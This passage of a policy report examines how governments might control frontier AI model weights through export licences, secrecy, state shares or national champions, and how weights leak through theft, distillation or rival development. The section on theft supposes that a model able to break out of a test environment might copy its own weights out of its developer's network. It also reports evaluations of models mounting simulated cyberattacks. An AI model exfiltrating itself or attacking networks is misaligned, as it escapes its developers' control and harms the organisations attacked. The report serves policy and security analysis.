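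The spokesperson said the revision was mainly meant to encourage open development and to stop the spread of dangerous AI, in particular tools that non-state groups or malicious organisations could use to attack critical infrastructure. They also called the revision routine and denied that it was aimed at any country.

The first reason explains the ban on malicious-code technology well but the controls on large models badly. A criminal who wants to misuse a restricted model can use the online service, which the draft exempts, or wait for an open release, which gets a near-automatic licence and comes without the developer's filters. The draft is strictest on closed weights and sales of ownership, where the recipients are mostly companies. Protecting Chinese technology from foreign buyers better explains that part of the draft, as the Manus case also suggests.

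Outside observers have mostly focused on the rivalry with Washington. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the draft as the latest limit on tools that China considers vital to its security and to competition with the United States. Wendy Cutler of the Asia Society told reporters that the proposal showed the fragility of the two countries' trade truce and that Washington might retaliate. Rong, from the Chinese side, sees the list partly as a bargaining chip in international talks on AI. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), written in July at FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, described a government caught between its open-source strategy and fear of what its own models could do to computer networks. These readings are compatible. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics cautioned that export control in China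 usually does not mean an export ban.

Comments on the draft closed on 15 November 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. An earlier revision took the ministries about a year. They published the draft on 30 December 2022, closed comments on 28 January 2023 and issued the new catalogue in December 2023. At the same pace, the AI entries would take effect in the autumn of 2027. Until they do, Chinese developers must register exports of the listed technologies but do not need the new licences.

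## State secrecy, state ownership and national champions

Under the American and Chinese licensing schemes, a company still owns the weights it has trained. A state that wants more control can make the weights secret, own them, take a share in the company, or choose one company to back. These options differ in who decides whether to release a model, who pays when the company loses money, and whom an injured person can sue, though people often call all of them nationalisation.

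### Four arrangements

The state forbids holders of classified technology to share it with anyone who lacks a security clearance. Private firms can hold such technology, and defence companies own a lot of it. A state-owned enterprise is a company that the state owns or controls through its shares. A government stake is a smaller holding of ordinary shares, with votes and dividends in proportion. A golden share is a special share that lets a government veto specified decisions, however little of the company it owns. A national champion is a private or partly state-owned company that the government favours over its rivals.

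| Arrangement | Who decides on release | Who bears losses | Whom an injured person can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified technology | Officials, by declassifying it | The firm, unless a government contract covers its costs | The firm, though secrecy can keep evidence out of court |
| State-owned enterprise | Ministers, or managers they appoint | Taxpayers | Usually the company |
| Government stake | The company | All shareholders, including the state | The company |
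| Golden share | The company, unless the veto covers release | The ordinary shareholders | The company |
| National champion | The company, under political pressure | Private investors, until the state rescues it | The company |

Legal responsibility is weakest when a government department does the work itself. People can sue the US federal government only where Congress has allowed it, and the main law that does so excludes harm from officials' policy choices. A bank that lost money because a federal laboratory released a dangerous model would probably have no case, but it could at least sue a private developer.

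Governments can combine these arrangements. The US government, for example, could classify a model's weights, let a favoured company keep ownership of them, and hold five percent of that company's shares.

### Secrecy and state monopoly in atomic energy

The United States once applied both secrecy and state ownership to a whole technology, atomic energy. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* transferred control of it from the army to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission took ownership of all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country and had to compensate private owners. Nobody else could own a plant able to make enough of either for a bomb. The commission could supply small amounts to hospitals and researchers, but had to take them back from anyone who ignored its safety rules. Uranium ore stayed in private hands, though its owners needed a licence to sell it. Inventors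 had to report discoveries useful for weapons or for making fissile material, and could not patent discoveries useful only for those purposes.

The 1946 Act defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using it to generate power, unless the commission had cleared the data for publication. Information ordinarily becomes classified when an official decides that it is secret. Restricted data is "born classified", as Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information*, which means it is secret from the moment it is produced, even by a private citizen who has never worked for the government. A physicist could in principle work out a bomb design at home and then have no right to keep it. Passing on restricted data with intent to harm the United States could carry the death penalty.

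Congress went this far partly because it could not find a narrower rule that worked. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft left basic science free and restricted only related technical information, but nobody managed to define the boundary between the two.

The commission seldom had to go to court. In 1950 it asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb, and the publisher destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies agreed to the commission's request to give up private research on enriching uranium with centrifuges. The only case against someone who refused came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb. The government won a preliminary injunction, then dropped the case after others published essentially the same information.

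Private firms entered the industry in stages. From 1951 the commission let companies send teams to study its reactor work, and there were eighteen teams by the end of 1954. That year a new Act allowed private ownership of nuclear plants, although the commission kept title to the fuel, as the encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)* explains. The Act also required the commission to declassify whatever it could without "undue risk", an easier test than before. In 1957 Congress capped the industry's liability for a nuclear accident and promised public money above what private insurers would cover, because companies would not build reactors without that protection. The state monopoly on fuel ended after 18 years, on 26 August 1964. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, Johnson (1964) called the change the most significant since 1954.

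### How far the atomic analogy fits weights

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the US government would be running a project to build superhuman AI by 2027 or 2028. He argued that no start-up could protect such a system from Chinese spies. He expected an arrangement closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, in which companies do the work under government direction, than to a military seizure of the laboratories.

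That arrangement resembles the 1946 Act's, under which contractors could run the commission's plants if they accepted its security rules and frequent inspection. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks outright seizure is unlikely in most democracies, but counts equity stakes, export controls and public computing as nationalisation already under way. No government project of Aschenbrenner's kind exists in late 2026, though his deadline has not passed. The government has already obtained much of what he thought would require one. The National Security Agency reportedly uses Mythos with Anthropic's engineers on hand, and the Commerce Department has shown it can take a model off the market with a letter.

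The atomic precedent fits weights in two ways. The McMahon draft failed because the same science served bombs and power stations, and one set of weights can likewise help with a spreadsheet or an attack on a bank. The second parallel is the need for secrecy before an official has reviewed the material. A laboratory may use a new model internally for weeks before anyone in government has looked at it, and ordinary classification cannot protect a file that no official has considered. Under a "born classified" rule, weights trained above a compute threshold would become secret as soon as training ended.

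The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is also a poor precedent for state ownership of frontier model weights. The government already owned the plants it had paid for, so the Act mostly moved property from one public body to another, and there was no civilian industry to displace. Private investors have paid for today's frontier models, and the US Constitution requires compensation when the state takes private property. The Atomic Energy Commission could also measure the plutonium it owned and take it back, but owning model weights would not let officials recall copied files.

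A company that has to keep its model secret loses its income, a problem that did not arise with the bomb, which needed no customers. The government could avoid this by classifying the weights file while still letting the public send prompts to the model. Arnold proposes roughly this for his middle tier of models.

Even then, secrecy would slow the work. Quist records that the wartime bomb project's rule of telling people only what their task required caused a significant delay at least once. A delay of a few weeks matters more to a developer whose lead over open models averages four months. Secrecy would also have to end much sooner than it did for reactors. Congress took eight years to open nuclear power to private firms and another ten to let them own the fuel, while a frontier model seldom keeps its lead for a year. The *Progressive* case suggests that the government would abandon a secrecy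 order once an equally good model was public.

### Shares, vetoes and taxes paid in stock

The Trump administration set two precedents for partial ownership in 2025, the year before the public proposals for AI. In August the government bought 433.3 million shares in the chipmaker Intel at $20.47 each, or 9.9 percent of the company. Intel said the $8.9 billion would come from federal grants it had won but not yet received. The government got no board seat and no right to inside information, and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also received an option to buy another five percent at $20 a share, usable only if Intel's stake in its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51 percent. The option gives Intel a financial reason to keep that stake without giving officials a say in anything else.

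President Trump required a golden share in US Steel in June 2025 before he would let the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy the firm. The share gives officials a direct say in how the company is run. *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* (Cooley, Carone and Liu, 2025) lists the decisions that need the president's consent, including moving the headquarters or legal home, transferring production or jobs abroad, cutting promised investment, buying American competitors, and closing some plants. The holder also appoints one director, and in November Trump named a Commerce Department lawyer to that seat (Trump, 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*).

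By then, the government had already used the share to stop US Steel from closing a plant in Granite City, Illinois, Fortune (2025) reported. The Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won't have* (2025) found in company filings that the powers belong to Trump personally while he is in office. A veto meant to protect national security therefore depends partly on who is president.

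In April 2026 OpenAI published a paper suggesting a public wealth fund that would pay citizens a share of the gains from AI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). In early July, Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted each leading developer to give the government five percent of its equity. Altman had first raised the idea of a government stake with Trump in early 2025.

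Trump liked the general idea. On 5 June he told reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). He added that "pieces could be given to the American public" and that people would like AI better for it, but he named no percentage. *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?*, a critical paper from the American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, explains that the administration cannot accept the shares and run a fund until Congress creates the fund, chooses an agency to hold the stock and sets rules for selling it.

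Senator Sanders's bill of 18 June goes much further. Companies with at least $200 million a year in AI sales would pay a one-time tax of 50 percent of their stock, in newly issued shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to issue 100 new ones to the government, halving every existing holder's stake. Firms that also do other business would have 90 days to split off their AI work. The bill's official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, puts the fund's value at $7 trillion. A 5 percent annual payout would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each person in the country.

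Seven commissioners would run the fund, with no more than four from one party. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, and one would have to be an expert in AI safety. The commissioners' representatives on company boards would have to pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even against the company's financial interest. Shareholders could not sue them for doing so. According to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, companies would bear any fall in value, not the federal government. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but payments to households would also fall. Roll Call (2026) judged in June that a Republican Congress was unlikely to pass the bill.

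The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders want full public ownership, but only of AI companies that fail. In August, their *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposed splitting each failed company in two. National laboratories would develop the models, and local or regional utilities would run the computers. Schneier and Sanders point out that a frontier model loses its value within months and that rivals give away models nearly as good, so investors may never get their money back.

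Bankruptcy looked closer for some companies than for others. Lichtenberg cites internal OpenAI documents that projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, while Anthropic was heading for its first profitable quarter. A state that bought a bankrupt laboratory would gain mainly the skill of its staff, because the weights would soon be out of date. Schneier and Sanders would pay the staff on civil-service scales and accept that some would leave.

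### Which of these would control the weights

None of these proposals specifically mentions model weights, so the answer depends on the rights that come with the shares. The table applies each set of terms to an AI developer.

| Terms | State's share | Control over the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Intel stake | 9.9% | None |
| US Steel golden share | One special share | A veto, if the list named weight transfers |
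| OpenAI's proposal | 5% of each company | None from the shares alone |
| Trump's "partnership" | Not specified | None described |
| Senator Sanders's bill | 50% | Power to block, but not to command |
| Schneier and Sanders | 100%, after failure | Full custody |

A shareholder with five percent cannot win a contested vote on its own. It also has no say in releases, because managers decide when to launch a product or open a data centre abroad, usually without a shareholder vote. Under the Intel terms, the government would also have no right to ask where the weights were stored.

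The golden share is the cheapest way to get a veto. Under its golden share, US Steel needs government consent to move production out of the country. A similar clause could require an AI developer to get consent before it publishes its weights, sends them abroad or sells the company. The requirement on sales would have covered the Manus sale. A gentler alternative is an option like the one at Intel, which could let the government buy shares cheaply if the weights left the country.

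Both would need leverage that the government may not have. Trump could demand a golden share in U.S. Steel because Nippon Steel needed his approval to buy the company, but an American laboratory with no foreign buyer needs no such approval. European governments would also face legal limits, since the European Court of Justice has ruled several golden shares illegal for restricting the free movement of capital. A veto would not prevent theft either, because it binds only the company.

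Senator Sanders's bill would give the state more power, but for different purposes. The fund would have half the votes and, as Sanders wrote in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, equal representation on each board. It could therefore block anything that needed board approval, but it would need someone else's support to pass a decision of its own. None of the commissioners' goals concerns foreign rivals. A commissioner who cared most about fair competition might favour publishing weights, while one who cared most about public safety might oppose it.

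Schneier and Sanders would have the state own the weights outright, and they want the most important models to become open. Public bodies have already released models this way. Swiss public universities published the weights of their Apertus model in 2025, and a government research institute in Abu Dhabi published its Falcon models in 2023. A state that owns the weights decides what happens to them, and it may choose to publish them.

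In June 2026 the Commerce Department controlled two of Anthropic's models for 18 days without owning any shares in the company. If a government wants to keep weights from rivals, a licence requirement does more than any of the share proposals short of full ownership, and it costs taxpayers less.

### Objections to public ownership, and replies

In *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*, Ma (2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House adviser, could almost back the plan as a "stupidity tax" on chief executives who had frightened the public. His deeper worry is that state ownership would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and that officials could use AI to rewrite history, enforce political conformity and watch citizens. He thinks America would then have beaten China only to end up with a similar system of social control.

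This objection is serious because chatbots, unlike steel mills, answer questions about politics. But it is more about what the models tell people than who holds the weights, and officials can pressure a company without owning any of it. Sacks himself defended the June order, under which the government decided who could use a private company's product. Shares would give officials another, less visible way to apply pressure, because a director's remark in a board meeting may leave no record, whereas a court can examine a letter imposing a licence requirement.

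The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues from history that even a minority state stake gives politicians control, and that the usual results are stagnation and favours for friends. Its clearest example is Renault. In April 2015 the French government wanted to keep double voting rights for long-term shareholders such as itself, while Renault's board wanted one vote per share. The economy minister spent about $1.3 billion to raise the state's holding temporarily from 15 to almost 20 percent, and the board lost. R Street's other example of a minority stake is Deutsche Telekom, in which the German state kept a large holding after privatisation in 1996. The company protected its old copper network, and German broadband fell behind.

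The Renault case shows that a state with a fifth of a company's shares can defeat its board, so the five percent stake might not stay as harmless as it looks. The Deutsche Telekom case is weaker evidence, because a former monopoly has reason to protect its old network whoever owns it, and R Street does not compare Deutsche Telekom with a former monopoly that the state had sold completely.

In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) reply that the important question is whether the public gets any say in how a handful of companies change work and public debate. They note that governments across Europe and Asia hold shares in large companies, including Volkswagen and Renault, and that by July the Intel stake was worth five times what the US government had paid. They also criticise the Trump administration for taking the stake with almost no public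 debate.

A gain on one stock over eleven months proves little about public ownership. The US government lost roughly $10 billion when it sold the shares it held after rescuing General Motors, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025). The democratic argument for public ownership is stronger, but it suits the Sanders bill much better than the existing deals, because a seven-member commission with a published mandate is open to public argument in a way that a president's personal veto over a steel company is not.

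### Champions and what became of them

A government can also leave a company in private hands and help it compete with foreign rivals. The United States did this with radio. In 1919 General Electric was about to sell its best long-distance transmitters to the British company Marconi, which dominated international radio. US Navy officers objected, so General Electric bought Marconi's American subsidiary and turned it into the Radio Corporation of America, or RCA. Foreigners could own no more than a fifth of RCA, and a naval officer attended its board meetings.

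RCA collected the radio patents of the country's largest electrical and telephone companies, and the United States stopped depending on a British firm for its overseas messages. The same patents let RCA decide who else could make radios and on what terms. In 1930 the Justice Department sued RCA, the national champion that the Navy had helped create, and a 1932 settlement forced General Electric and Westinghouse to give up their RCA shares.

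Congress created Comsat in 1962 to run the American part of a worldwide satellite network. Private investors and telephone companies owned it, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. Its first satellite, Early Bird, began relaying calls and television across the Atlantic in 1965. Comsat managed the international network, Intelsat, which soon served most of the world.

American customers could buy capacity on Intelsat only through Comsat. When a would-be competitor sued, a federal appeals court ruled in 1991 that antitrust law did not apply to what Comsat did as the country's official representative in Intelsat. That protection made Comsat harder to sue than an ordinary company, although the government owned none of it. The monopoly lasted into the late 1990s, and Lockheed Martin bought Comsat in 2000.

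Airbus is the hardest case for opponents of national champions, and R Street concedes that its record is mixed. European governments set it up around 1970 because no private European firm could challenge the American aircraft makers. Airbus matched Boeing's deliveries after about thirty years and has delivered more airliners than Boeing every year since 2019. But political interference, which the head of Airbus called "a poison", cost it money. Its A380 airliner ran more than two years late, which R Street blames on how the governments had split the work between countries, and its parent company initially lost $7 billion. When Airbus had to cut jobs, the French president and the German chancellor negotiated over whose workers would go.

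RCA, Comsat and Airbus all achieved what their governments first wanted, but governments rarely publicize the champions that failed. R Street's list of European disappointments includes the Concorde airliner and Minitel, a French forerunner of the web. The three successes also came in industries where a good design sells for decades, and a government that backed the wrong aircraft engine could correct the mistake in the next generation. An AI developer that falls a year behind has to compete with models that anyone can download for free. The case for national champions also gives little support for withholding weights, because all three companies grew by selling abroad.

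In 2017 China's science ministry named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech-recognition firm iFlytek as a national team and gave each a field to lead. Of the five Chinese companies behind the strongest open weights in 2026, only Alibaba was on that list. Xiaomi joined a longer list in 2019, and the other three were founded in 2019 or later. The state has since invested in companies that were already succeeding, such as Z.ai, which has received money from funds run by several Chinese cities. Chinese state bodies also use a form of golden share, such as a 1 percent stake in ByteDance's main subsidiary in China that comes with a board seat.

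Mistral is Europe's clearest national champion, and its investors include the French public investment bank. The European Union spends mainly on shared computing centres that many firms can use, which spreads the risk. India may go further than France. Kalash cites reports that the Indian government could take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a leading Indian developer, in return for public support.

The Gulf states have the closest ties to their AI companies. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched Humain in 2025 and owns it. The national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates chairs G42, the main AI company in Abu Dhabi. Such ties bring capital and electricity, though they can also make foreign customers wary. None of the national champions outside China has a frontier model, and China's record does not suggest that officials can pick winners early, since DeepSeek grew out of a hedge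 fund that no ministry had chosen.

### A state that regulates and profits

A champion or a partly state-owned company can also influence the government that backs it. American Action Forum expects companies to use the government's seat on the board to argue for rules that keep new competitors out. It also expects customers to choose suppliers for their political connections. Analysts already feared that companies might order chips from Intel to please the president. A fund with shares in every large developer could also weaken competition between them. American law generally forbids one person to sit on the boards of two competing companies, because the companies might stop competing. Under the Sanders bill, the government's directors at rival companies would be different people, but they would have the same employer and the same goals. The bill forbids the fund to coordinate competition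 between the companies, but American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this.

A government that owns shares in a developer has a conflict of interest when it regulates that developer. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and a new safety rule would cut its value by a tenth. A government with 5 percent of the shares would lose $5 billion by adopting the rule, and one with half would lose $50 billion. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that the government also buys from these companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them.

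Part of this conflict already exists. The federal government takes 21 percent of a profitable company's taxable income, a bigger claim on profits than a five percent stake. But tax revenue comes from every company, so the Treasury has no reason to favor one over another, as a shareholder would. If the government held shares in OpenAI but not in Anthropic, any order that hurt Anthropic would look suspicious, however good the reasons. Altman's version, in which every leading developer contributes, would reduce that problem but still give the government a reason to protect the leaders as a group from newcomers.

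Companies can see an advantage in giving the government a stake. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, notes that the offer raises a regulatory conflict. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the laboratories want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. Kalash reasons that a small equity stake may cost companies less than strict rules or a forced break-up.

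The danger with weights is greatest where the state profits from the exports it licenses. This has happened with chips. Fortune reported that Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China, so the officials who judge whether a sale is safe work for a government that earns money when they approve it. A similar deal for model weights would give Washington a financial reason to approve their export. Government shares in an AI company would have a similar effect, because foreign sales raise the company's value.

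Kalash proposes rules to limit the damage. A separate fund would hold the shares, not the ministry that regulates or buys AI. The fund would have few or no votes, and the companies would get no immunity from lawsuits or antitrust law and no promise of rescue. These rules would remove most of the conflict, but also nearly all the control that might make the shares useful for security. A government that wants both money and a veto over weights would do better to use a passive fund for the money and a licensing law for the veto. Separating such roles can take decades. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power from the 1950s until Congress split the two jobs in 1974.

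## Whether the status would keep weights from rivals

Licensing, secrecy and ownership all give a state some control over where weights go. According to Premise 4, this control is enough to keep the weights from rivals for a useful time. A rival can steal the weights, but even without them it can distill the model through the paid service or train a comparable one itself. The legal status of the weights affects some of these routes much more than others.

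### Theft

A licence requirement binds people who would apply for a licence. It would not stop a foreign intelligence service from copying weights from a data centre in Virginia, which is already illegal under American law. The storage conditions in the January 2025 rule would have made theft harder, but they were conditions for sending weights abroad and set no standard for the original copy at home. Secrecy or state ownership could do more, because the government would then decide how the company guards the original, though how much more depends on how well companies guard it now.

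The usual scale for weight security comes from a RAND study published in May 2024. Each of its five levels is defined by the strongest attacker that a system could probably hold off.

| Level | Attacker the system can probably stop | Attacker's budget, up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Lone professionals looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
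| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion |

RAND thought level 5 was out of reach at the time and would take years of work with help from national security agencies. It also said companies could immediately start keeping all copies of the weights on a few controlled systems, giving fewer people access to them, narrowing the software interfaces that staff use, and paying outsiders to test the defences.

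Companies later adopted some of these measures. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protection with the release of Claude Opus 4 and described more than 100 controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. Such limits work because weight files are so large. But the standard was meant to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, and it expressly excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. That puts it at about RAND's third level, too low for the attackers that the strategic-asset argument is about. OpenAI tightened its rules that summer, according to the Financial Times, by keeping staff out of projects they did not work on and blocking unapproved outside connections.

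Since then the models have become part of the threat. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Anthropic's report that a preview of its most advanced model found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. Developers guard their weights with the same kinds of software. Woodward and Rogoyski also mention Meta's disclosure in August 2026 that its AI had hacked another company, which came two weeks after OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face. A model that can break out of a test environment might one day copy weights out of its developer's network. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked research on AI systems attacking their own hosts fifth for cost-effectiveness. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix security flaws, and they get the models first as long as the best weights stay closed.

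Few losses of model weights are publicly known, and no confirmed case involves a state taking frontier weights. In March 2023 Meta's first LLaMA model appeared on file-sharing sites about a week after Meta began sending the weights to approved researchers. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked an early version of one of its models. People with authorized access caused both leaks, so limits on who may receive weights would have helped more than better security on the developer's servers.

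Other thefts have involved know-how, which a control on weights alone would not cover. The New York Times reported in 2024 that an intruder had got into OpenAI's internal message boards in early 2023 and taken details of its designs, but had not reached its models. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of economic espionage over files about Google's AI chips and the software that links them together.

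### Hardware that guards weights, and rules that require it

Hardware can protect weights even from someone who is already inside the network. In confidential computing, the weights stay encrypted in storage and on their way to the chip. Before the chip gets the key, it sends a signed statement of which software it is running, and a separate key server checks it against an approved list. The chip then decrypts the weights only inside a sealed area that the machine's administrators cannot read. Nvidia has sold data-centre chips with a form of this since the H100.

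A secure weight module would go further by keeping the weights, and every calculation that needs them, inside a tamper-resistant unit. The unit would take in prompts and return answers, and it would have no function for copying the weights. Gekker's experts ranked confidential computing fourth for importance, but neither it nor the module is in their top six for cost-effectiveness. A shared library of security guidance came first on that list, followed by standards for expert break-in tests. The hardware is probably worth having, but a company can take cheaper measures sooner.

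A law could require most of this without controlling exports or buying shares. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already defines the attackers that privately owned nuclear plants must be able to withstand, and its inspectors stage mock attacks to check. A similar law for AI could set RAND's fourth security level as the minimum for any developer whose models are found in testing to have dangerous abilities, and require outside audits and reports of break-ins. The January 2025 rule shows that officials can write such requirements in detail, though they wrote them for copies held abroad.

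Supporters of state custody can object that every control slows researchers down, which gives companies a reason to do the minimum. A standard that binds all domestic developers equally removes much of that reason, but not the pressure from foreign developers. Level 5 is harder because it might mean disconnecting the systems that hold the weights from the internet, and a model kept that way could hardly serve paying customers. A government that wanted that much protection would have to pay for it, most naturally through a state project or a defence contract.

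The government also has to supply some protection itself, whoever owns the weights, because companies cannot vet staff against intelligence files or threaten a foreign state with retaliation. Deterrence came first in Gekker's ranking. Calling weights a strategic asset helps with deterrence because a country that threatens retaliation has to say what it would retaliate over, though a president can say that without a licensing regime.

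### Distillation

Stronger security for weights does not prevent distillation, because the copier needs only the model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It based this on account and network records and, for Moonshot, on details that matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic described these records but did not publish them, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. OpenAI complained to a House committee about DeepSeek the same month.

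After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of distilling from Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities taken from American models.

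DeepSeek had answered an earlier accusation from OpenAI in 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on the R1 model. It told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that the web pages used to train its base model included AI-written text. The denial covers only R1 and does not address the exchanges that Anthropic counted.

Distillation seems to have helped, but it probably can't account for most of Moonshot's progress. If each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges yielded 2,000 tokens, the total would be 6.8 billion tokens. Moonshot reported using 15.5 trillion, over 2,000 times as many, for the first stage of training its earlier K2 model. The copied answers would matter in the later stage, when a developer trains the model on set tasks, because a stronger model's answers save much of the work of devising and grading those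 tasks. Moonshot would still have needed the chips, data and skill for everything before that.

The Decoder thinks K3's weak results on hacking tests fit the accusation. American services block many hacking requests, so a copier would collect few good answers about hacking. That is a reasonable guess, but the British and American testers did not draw that conclusion. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which is strong at hacking, came out about two months later. If filtered services cannot teach a model to hack, Z.ai must have developed that ability mostly through its own work.

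Asset status would add little against this route. A licence for the weights would not apply, since the file never moves. A licence for using the service would apply, but Anthropic already refused to sell to customers in China, and it says the accounts were fraudulent. The licence requirement would have repeated that ban and mainly burdened honest foreign users, though it would add legal penalties and give federal investigators a reason to help. Checking customers' identities, limiting bulk use and warning other companies about suspicious accounts would do more, and the committee's recommendations include sharing threat information and penalising "illicit extraction". The committee also found that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models, a trade that controls on weights or prompts would not stop.

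### Independent development

A rival can train its own model, so how far it lags limits what any control can achieve. Most published estimates of that lag are for open models, most of them Chinese.

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average gap in general ability since January 2026 at 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148 with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 training operations, far below the 10^26 threshold in the American and Chinese rules. GPT-5 had scored 150 less than six months earlier with perhaps 6.6 × 10^25, a figure that Epoch AI labels speculative. By these estimates, Moonshot came within two points of GPT-5 with about a tenth of the compute.

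Hacking ability is the strongest case for denying weights to rivals, and the British government's testers have measured it most carefully. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested each model on 70 problems, with five attempts at each. The problems ranged from some that a data analyst might solve to some that require ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, UK AISI had found gaps of six to ten months. The American institute, CAISI (2026), also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability on par with that of a closed model from February, but its overall ability on par with that of GPT-5.2, from the previous December.

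UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. It also warned that it could not predict from its result whether open models would match the jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

### The assessment of Kimi K3

Kimi K3 was an early test of that. Moonshot offered it as a service on 16 July, and the two institutes published their joint assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) on 23 July, before the weights were public.

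The test on browser flaws was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model a known flaw and scores how far the model gets towards a working exploit, from reproducing a crash up to running any code an attacker chooses. K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. K3 never completed the final stage, so all its points came from partial progress.

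In the simulated company network, each model had up to 100 million tokens to work through the 32 steps. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, K3 reached step 17, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. The institutes concluded from K3's one complete run that it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

The institutes called these results preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited them to a few tests, and K3's overall hacking score rests on ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error is wider than for other models. The institutes ran the American models without the outer safeguards that customers encounter. The simulated network has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberate path to the goal, so completing it does not show that a model could get through a well-run bank's defences. The comparison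 between models matters more for premise 4 than the absolute scores, and K3 was well behind on both tests.

The gap soon narrowed. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", five months after Mythos Preview's announcement. Anthropic benefits from the idea that unguarded open models are dangerous, but others also found GLM-5.3 strong. In tests by Irregular, the security-testing company that employs Gekker, it completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open model, though still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working attacks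 on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. The attacks used flaws for which the browser's developers had already written fixes, which is easier than finding new ones. The best single estimate of the lag is probably Barry's figure of six to seven months, based on Epoch AI's hacking index.

Chinese developers may also be able to do more than their public models show. In October Moonshot announced that it had removed hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, saying it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). Moonshot could still train a private model on that data. Nobody outside China can measure a model that Moonshot or a state agency keeps private, so the published lags are best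 read as upper estimates of the Chinese state's lag.

### Months of denial: a calculation

These figures allow a rough calculation. Let L be the number of months until the weights leak and E the number until a rival has an equal model of its own. The rival goes without for whichever is shorter:

Months of denial = min(L, E)

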